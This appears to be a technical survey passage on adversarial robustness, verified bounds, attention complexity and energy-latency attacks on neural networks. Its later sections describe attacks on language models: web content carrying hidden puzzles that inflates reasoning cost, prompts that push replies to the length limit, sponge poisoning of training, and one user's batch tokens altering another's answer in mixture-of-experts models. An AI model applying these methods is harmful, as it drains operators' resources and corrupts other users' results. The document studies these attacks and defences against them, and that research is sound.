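Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more computation could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas of the type

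loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Settings chosen with these formulas produced a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost three points above the previous record. The formulas also predict that accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This is a long extrapolation, since their best network used on the order of 10²¹.

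To understand the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their network. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Such an answer is a failure under the corrupted-instance criterion, even though the true label has arguably changed.

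If people would label every other altered test image correctly, their accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is suggestive, but all three people belonged to the research team, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49%. Removing them can only raise the score, because the team checked only images the network had gotten wrong.

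Progress since then has been slow, as the formulas predict. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, one network design scored 63.96% after training with a million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million and a longer training run. They also trained classifiers to match the internal values of an image generator. This raised their best CIFAR-10 score, achieved with a vision transformer, from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, it raised a convolutional network's score from 54.34% to 56.42% and a vision transformer's from 54.88% to 55.53%. All these results are below the leaderboard's best.

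### Attack scores and certified scores

The highest certified accuracies in the 2026 verification competition's table are far below the attack scores for the same limits on CIFAR-10:

| Max-norm limit | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.04% | 91.74% (Huang and colleagues) |
| 8/255 | 35.49% | 75.28% (Amini and colleagues) |

The two columns describe different networks. For a single network, the gap between the scores consists of images that no attack has broken and no verifier has certified. For each of these images, either the certificate is too loose or the attacks are too weak to find an adversarial input that exists.

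For the certified network at 8/255, only 1.34% of images are undecided, so its robust accuracy on the test set is at most 36.83%. A loose certificate is therefore not the main reason for its low score. Training made the network easy to verify but left it with an ordinary accuracy of only 57.19%.

The uncertainty is much greater for the network that scored 75.28%. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from what a verifier could prove up to that figure. Salman and colleagues found that relaxed bounds can be very loose on networks not trained for verification. Attacks also miss failures, as SuperSimple's gradient attack did in the 2026 competition.

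For strongly trained image classifiers, loose certificates are probably the larger cause. Replacing a plain gradient attack with AutoAttack lowered the four ImageNet scores by only 1.6 to 4.3 points. But this is weak evidence, because different attacks can miss the same adversarial inputs, and the broken defences had also looked secure until someone tried a new kind of attack.

### Images outside the ball

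A high attack score applies only to the ball the attack searched. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search beyond that ball for pictures that two robust classifiers would confidently place in different classes. Their search method needs no gradients, so obfuscated gradients could not hinder it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these pictures.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6–51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority choice of the other participants matched the individual's 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design limits what the classifiers' figures can show, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree. A person's choice matches exactly one of them, so the average over the four has to be 50%. A better comparison uses 17 robust classifiers that played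 no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore often depart from the view of these pictures that people share, even though every classifier had withstood most attacks inside its ball.

### Text

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens. This set is finite, so any failure score has a maximum on it, but a program that checked a billion inputs per second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to check them all.

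The set can be very large for images as well as text. If colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR image contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, about 10³⁷⁸⁰. But these images fill a box, so a verifier can bound the output for all of them in one calculation, and a small change to a pixel gives another valid image that usually shows the same thing. Text differs because no token lies halfway between two others.

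No norm ball contains exactly the texts that preserve a sentence's meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" differ in one word, while "This medicine does no harm" has no word in common with the first sentence and means nearly the same. An allowed set based on the number of changed words would include the sentence with the opposite meaning and exclude the paraphrase. If the allowed set instead contains every text up to some length, its boundary is exact, but computing the failure score still requires judging open-ended answers, which usually have no single correct label.

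*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* suggests that making AI systems behave as intended on all text and image inputs may be even harder than making image classifiers do so, which is still an unsolved problem. Attack experiments on text, like those on images, can prove that a defence fails but not that it works, because a stronger search might still find a failure. Researchers who ran adaptive evaluations in 2025 overcame most of the published language-model defences they tested.

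## Running time that depends on the input

An attacker's failure score can also measure the resources, such as time or energy, that a network uses on an input. The worst-case score is then a worst-case complexity in the classical sense. A fixed feedforward network uses the same resources on every input, but many deployed systems don't. A language model's reply may be one word or several thousand, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero.

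### The cost of attention

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update these lists in a series of layers. Each layer includes a step called attention, which passes information between tokens. The layer computes three short vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates) of one token's query and the other's key. It then raises e to the power of each score, scales the results so that they add up to 1 for each query, and uses them as weights in an average of the values.

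In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) count the operations in attention for n tokens and vectors with d coordinates. The scores take about n²d operations, the exponentials and the scaling take about n² each, and the averages take another n²d. Doubling the length of a text therefore quadruples the number of operations.

They also prove that no method is substantially faster on every input if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis concerns logical formulas with v variables and clauses of any fixed length. Trying every assignment takes about 2^v steps, and the hypothesis states that no constant c below 1 allows a method with 2^(cv) steps for all clause lengths. The proof passes through several intermediate problems, but a formula with 20 variables and m clauses illustrates the idea:

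1. Split the variables into two groups of ten. Each group has 1,024 possible assignments.
2. Turn each assignment of the first group into a query and each assignment of the second into a key, so that their dot product is the number of clauses the two together make true. Two coordinates per clause are enough.
3. Multiply the keys by 2·ln 1,024, about 13.9. Each additional true clause then multiplies the exponential by 1,024², about a million.
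4. For each query, add up the exponentials over all the keys.

Let E be the exponential of a pair that makes all but one of the clauses true. Every sum is at most 1,024·E if the formula is unsatisfiable, and at least one sum is 1,024²·E or more if it is satisfiable, so the sums are enough to tell which is the case. With v variables, n is 2^(v/2), so an attention method that took n^1.9 steps would determine whether the formula is satisfiable in about 2^(0.95v) steps. The example leaves out the scaling step, but the limit also holds with scaling, for both exact results and results with a bounded relative error.

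The proof needs large exponents, because one matching pair has to stand out from n others. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that when d grows in proportion to log n, an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time if every entry of the queries, keys and values is much smaller than √(log n). If the entries may reach a certain multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can approximate attention in substantially less than quadratic time, again assuming the hypothesis. For a million tokens, √(ln n) is about 3.7.

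The fast algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. In the simplest case each query q and key k is a single number, and

e^(qk) ≈ 1 + qk + q²k²/2 + q³k³/6 + …

The program sums the keys, their squares, their cubes and so on once, then uses these few totals for every query, so it avoids computing all n² pairs. If qk lies between −1 and 1, six terms give the exponential to within 0.002. If qk can reach 10, the same accuracy takes 31 terms. More coordinates also increase the computation, because the program needs a total for every product of coordinates. With terms up to the fifth power, there are 3,003 such products for ten coordinates and about 11 million for 64, which is more than the number of tokens in most texts.

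Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues write in *Support Basis* that the assumption of small entries rarely holds in practice. The lower bound, in turn, allows arbitrary queries and keys, but a trained model computes them from text with fixed weights and may never produce the hard cases. Many published shortcuts avoid the quadratic running time, for example by comparing each token with only some of the others. Duman Keles and colleagues point out that few of these shortcuts have a proved limit on their error, which an adversarial input might make large.

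### The cost of a whole reply

Attention is only part of the cost. In a standard transformer with ℓ layers and lists of w numbers, each layer has about 12w² weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token. Comparing a token with t tokens, including itself, and averaging their values takes about 4tw more operations. A language model generates its reply one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. If it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, a prompt of n tokens and a reply of T tokens take about

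ℓ·(24w²N + 2wN²) operations, where N = n + T.

For a model with 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, which has about 6.4 billion weights in its layers, the formula gives these totals:

| Tokens in prompt and reply | Multiplying by weights | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.29 × 10¹³ | 0.03 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 10,000 | 1.29 × 10¹⁴ | 0.26 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100,000 | 1.29 × 10¹⁵ | 2.62 × 10¹⁵ | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |

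The formula depends only on the length of the text, not on its content. A 100-token prompt takes about 300 times as much computation with a reply of 99,900 tokens as with a reply of 900. Without a limit on T, there may be no worst case, because a model can repeat a phrase forever without producing the end marker. Capping T turns the formula into a worst-case bound for every prompt of a given length, with no need to search for the prompt that takes the most computation or to check the weights.

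### Guarantees when a prediction may be wrong

Some programs use a learned prediction to save time or money. The prediction may come from a network with adversarial inputs, so the program should have a guarantee that holds even when the prediction is wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar, 2018) divides the time or money a program uses by the least it could have used with hindsight, and studies how this ratio depends on the prediction's error. Consistency is the ratio when the prediction is right, and robustness is the largest ratio over all possible predictions, however wrong. Lower values are better for both.

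Their main example is ski rental. Someone will ski for an unknown number of days. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs b, so the hindsight cost is the smaller of b and the number of days. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to buy on day b, which never costs more than twice the hindsight cost. An idle server poses the same problem, since staying on uses energy every second, while shutting down means using a fixed amount of energy to restart.

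Now suppose that a forecast of the number of days is available. Following it blindly gives a perfect consistency of 1, but if it wrongly promises a short season, the skier may go on renting for years. Purohit and colleagues choose a number λ between 0 and 1 that expresses distrust of the forecast. If the forecast is at least b, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ. For b = 100 the rule gives:

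| λ | Purchase day if the forecast is 100 or more | Purchase day if it is below 100 | Consistency, 1 + λ | Robustness, 1 + 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With λ = 0.5 and a correct forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, which costs 149 instead of 100. If the season ends on day 50, the cost is still 149, but renting throughout would have cost 50, so the ratio is 2.98. If the forecast is for a short season but the season is long, the skier rents for 199 days before buying and pays 299 instead of 100.

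Changing the purchase day can't improve both guarantees. Suppose the forecast is long and the skier rents for a share κ of b days before buying. A correct forecast then gives a ratio of 1 + κ, and a season that ends just after the purchase gives about 1 + 1/κ, so lowering one raises the other. Choosing the day at random can improve both. For large b and λ = 0.5, the randomised rule of Purohit and colleagues has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54, measured by expected cost.

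Between these extremes, the guarantee weakens gradually as the forecast error grows. If the forecast is off by η days, the ratio for the fixed rule is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)·H), where H is the hindsight cost. With λ = 0.5, a forecast of 100 days and a season of 90, the skier pays 149 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.66 compared with the bound of 1.72.

Purohit and colleagues apply the same approach to a server that runs several jobs of unknown length and aims to minimize the sum of their finishing times. If the lengths were known, running the shortest job first would achieve the minimum, while giving every job an equal share of the processor at most doubles it. The server can combine the two methods, for example by spending 80% of its capacity on the job with the shortest predicted length and dividing the other 20% equally among all jobs. If the predictions are correct, the sum is at most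 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the minimum. If they are useless, every job still finishes within five times the time it would take under equal sharing alone, so the sum is at most 5 × 2 = 10 times the minimum. A user who disguises a long request as a short one can delay the others, but only within this limit.

### Learned indexes

A database uses an index to find records. If the keys are sorted, binary search finds one among a billion in about 30 comparisons, because each comparison halves the remaining range. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the key's position, then searching near the prediction.

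A search can start at the predicted position, move away in steps that double in size until it passes the key, and then use binary search on the last interval. If the prediction is off by η places, this takes about 2·log₂ η comparisons, which is about 14 for an error of 100 and at most about 60 for a billion keys. A good model saves time, and even the worst model only doubles the number of comparisons that binary search needs. Kraska and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee by using a conventional index in place of the parts of the model that predict badly.

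Attackers can still make the predictions worse by adding chosen keys to the training data. Evgenios Kornaropoulos, Silei Ren and Roberto Tamassia showed in 2020 that this can multiply the prediction error of a two-stage learned index by up to 300. With the doubling search, a 300-fold increase adds only about 16 comparisons to each lookup.

Indexes that also accept new keys are more vulnerable to attack, because they have to move data and retrain their models. Rui Yang, Kornaropoulos and Yue Cheng (2023) attacked one such index, ALEX, in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*. Chosen insertions slowed it down by a factor of up to 1,641 compared with ordinary use, and in another attack a few hundred insertions exhausted its memory. The logarithmic bound on lookups does not cover insertions.

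### Four sources of variation

| Source | What depends on the input | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | How many units output 0, so that a chip can skip their multiplications | Cost with no zeros |
| Early exits | The layer at which the network is confident enough to stop | Cost of all the layers and exits |
| Expert routing | How evenly tokens spread over the processors | All tokens go to the same processor |
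| Output length | How many tokens the model generates | Unlimited without a cap |

The four-unit network g from the first section illustrates sparsity. At (0, 0, 0) all four units output 0, so a chip that skips zeros avoids every multiplication in the last step. At (1, 1, 1) all four units are active, so the chip avoids none.

In transformers with expert routing, layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to one or a few of them. The number of operations per token stays the same, but the experts often run on different processors, and the layer can't finish until the busiest one does. If 1,024 tokens are spread evenly over eight experts, each expert processes 128, but if all the tokens go to one expert, the expert computation takes about eight times as long.

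### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced inputs that maximise a network's energy use or response time without being longer than ordinary inputs. They searched for them by repeatedly combining and altering the candidates that used the most energy or time. In the white-box version they estimated energy or time from the network's internal values, and in the black-box version they only measured it.

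On language tasks, the increase varied widely. These white-box results compare energy and time on a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics processor with the values for ordinary text of the same size:

| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 15 | 1.1× | 1.1× | 0.9× |
| Comparing two sentences (MNLI) | 50 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
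| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

According to the abstract, sponge examples "frequently" raise both energy use and running time by a factor of 30. In this table, energy use rises by a factor of about 30 for translation into German, but by far less for several other tasks. The text of the paper gives maxima of 26 for energy and 30 for time, the reverse of the table. In a separate test, another English–German translator used 41 times as much energy and took 43 times as long on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, it used 34 times as much energy and took 26 times as long.

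The increase has two main causes. Language models split unfamiliar words into many tokens. One typing error in a 16-letter word raised its token count from four to seven. A translation model also generates its output token by token, so an input that leads to a long translation takes far more computation. Sponge examples made for one translator had a much smaller effect when used on others without measuring them. On the graphics processor, they took 1.6 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary text.

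Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, which they could query without seeing the model, the hardware or the energy use. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest 50-character input took about 6 seconds. This factor of 6,000 compares the slowest response with an average one, so it doesn't describe a typical sponge example. The attack reached this level in all four runs, using about 200,000 queries across the experiments. Some slow inputs produced translations thousands of characters long. The researchers informed Microsoft of the weakness.

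### Flat images and early exits

Shumailov and colleagues found much less to exploit in image classifiers, because most classifiers convert every image to a fixed size. In their simulation of a chip that skips zeros and compresses data in memory, sponge images raised energy use by 1–3%, too little to measure reliably on a graphics processor.

The simulation also gives an upper bound on what a stronger attack could achieve. On ordinary images, skipping zeros saved 13% to 29% of the energy, depending on the network, so an image that removed all of these savings would raise energy use by 15% to 41%. For a tighter bound, Shumailov and colleagues used interval bound propagation to find internal values that are zero for every possible image. In ResNet-18, at most 98.1% of the values could be nonzero, compared with 86.9% for ordinary images and 89.6% for the best sponge images.

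*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) reports that images with large areas of a single colour activate more units than other images. A filter that looks for a pattern, such as the difference between neighbouring pixels, gives values close to 0 on a flat area. The network then rescales these values and adds a constant, whose effect is more often positive than negative. If a filter's output on a detailed image is spread evenly between −1 and 1, adding 0.1 makes 55% of the values positive. On a flat image, where every value is 0, adding 0.1 makes all of them positive, so the ReLU sets none of them to 0.

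In ResNet-18, the share of nonzero values after the ReLUs was 59% for ordinary photographs, 67% for the sponge images from both earlier methods and 71% for nearly uniform images. The hundred most active ordinary photographs reached 68%. An image can therefore activate many units without looking unusual, and a camera pointed at a plain wall might produce one. On some other networks the earlier methods still activated slightly more units, but they took far more computation. Müller and Quiring measured the share of active units rather than energy, so these percentages can't be converted directly into battery life.

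Early exits allow larger increases in running time. A network with early exits has small classifiers between its layers and stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a network has ten blocks that each take the same amount of computation, and 80% of images leave after the third. An image then passes through 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 blocks on average. An attacker who makes every image pass through all ten blocks increases the average computation by a factor of 2.3, while the worst case stays at ten blocks.

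Sanghyun Hong and colleagues carried out such attacks against four multi-exit designs in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2021), using two collections of small images. Small changes to the images removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. When a small device ran the first layers and sent difficult images to a server, responses took 1.5 to 5 times as long. Training the networks on altered images gave only limited protection.

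*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of this research, also covers attacks on object detectors. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes one of these, in which a patch in the image produces a large number of overlapping candidate boxes. The network takes about as long as before, but the program that sorts through the boxes slows down.

### Spiking networks

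Raptis and Stratigopoulos studied spiking networks, whose resource use depends much more directly on the input. The units exchange brief pulses over a series of time steps, and on specialised chips nearly all the energy goes into delivering these pulses. The input is also a set of pulses, for instance from a camera that records only changes in brightness.

The attacker adds or removes pulses so that the network does more work but gives the same answer. When the researchers optimised the changes for each input, pulse deliveries rose by a factor of 1.5 for handwritten digits, 1.6 for spoken digits and 2.6 for gestures, and at least 98% of predictions stayed the same. Computing changes for every input takes too long for a device that runs continuously, so they also tested one fixed pattern for all inputs. This raised pulse deliveries by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24 and lowered accuracy by 6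 to 10 percentage points, a drop that a user might notice.

They estimated the energy rather than measuring it on the chip, multiplying the number of deliveries by 23.6 trillionths of a joule, a published value for Intel's Loihi 1. For gestures, the fixed pattern would add about 0.8 thousandths of a joule to each classification. At one classification per second, this comes to 70 joules a day or 7 watt-hours a year, which the researchers describe as meaningful battery drain. A phone battery holds about twice the yearly amount, so the harm seems small unless the device has a tiny battery or runs the network much more often.

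An attacker who can influence training can make the network activate more units on every input, without altering the inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack, called *sponge poisoning*. It can remove almost all the benefit of a chip that skips zeros, even if the attacker controls only a few of the training updates. Cinà and colleagues found that repairing such a network may be too expensive for most users.

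### Inputs that prolong reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps varies from question to question. In *OverThink*, Abhinav Kumar and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in web content that a model consults while answering. The models still answered the user's question correctly but reasoned for much longer, with slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. The tests covered OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1. All have newer successors, for which the slowdowns may differ. A company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack, but its computing bill would rise.

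In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2025), Jianshuo Dong and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. With access to the weights, they found prompts that made replies 2 to 13 times as long and used more than 90% of the length limit. Because the replies came so close to the limit, a higher limit would probably have allowed a larger increase.

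Some questions make a model run for longer even though nobody designed them to. Chenrui Fan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models write much longer replies when a question lacks information needed to answer it. A person would usually ask for the missing information.

### What caps and timeouts cost ordinary users

Shumailov and colleagues propose a simple defence. Before deployment, the operator measures how much computation ordinary inputs require and sets a limit, and the system returns an error when an input exceeds it. The limit provably bounds the computation used in each run, whatever the attacker does.

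A limit on running time also has a bounded effect on ordinary users. Suppose the system stops any request whose running time reaches k times the average for ordinary requests. An attacker can then raise the running time of a request to at most k times that average. At most 1/k of ordinary requests can reach the limit, because a larger share would by itself push the average above its actual value. The system therefore interrupts at most 5% of ordinary requests when k = 20, while for k = 3 the share could be as high as a third, although it is often much lower. The interrupted requests are the longest-running ones, which for a reasoning model probably include many of the hardest questions. Raising the limit for these users also lets attackers' requests run just as long.

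A cap on tokens limits the number of operations, but the user may still wait a long time if the server is busy. A timeout limits the wait, but whether a request finishes depends on the hardware and on other users. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and response time sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations, so a timeout tuned on one could interrupt ordinary requests on the other. With either limit, the system has already done the computation by the time it stops, and the user may get no answer.

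A self-driving car needs more than an error message. Shumailov and colleagues say such a system must be designed for its worst-case performance and, if necessary, have a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. Engineers can also remove the variation in running time by running every layer on every input. In the ten-block example, this raises the ordinary computation from 4.4 blocks to 10, so every input always takes as much computation as the attack would have caused.

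Limiting the number of requests doesn't bound the total computation, because a sponge example makes each request take more computation. A daily token limit is better but still imprecise. For the model with 32 layers, one request with 100,000 tokens takes about three times as many operations as a hundred requests with 1,000 tokens each, because the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the length.

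With expert routing, a cap can affect even users whose requests need little computation. Some systems limit the number of tokens that each expert accepts from a batch, which may combine requests from several users. Tokens above the limit skip the expert or go to another one. Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and Itay Yona showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), using a small experimental setup, that one user's requests can use up an expert's limit and change the model's answer to another user's request in the same batch.
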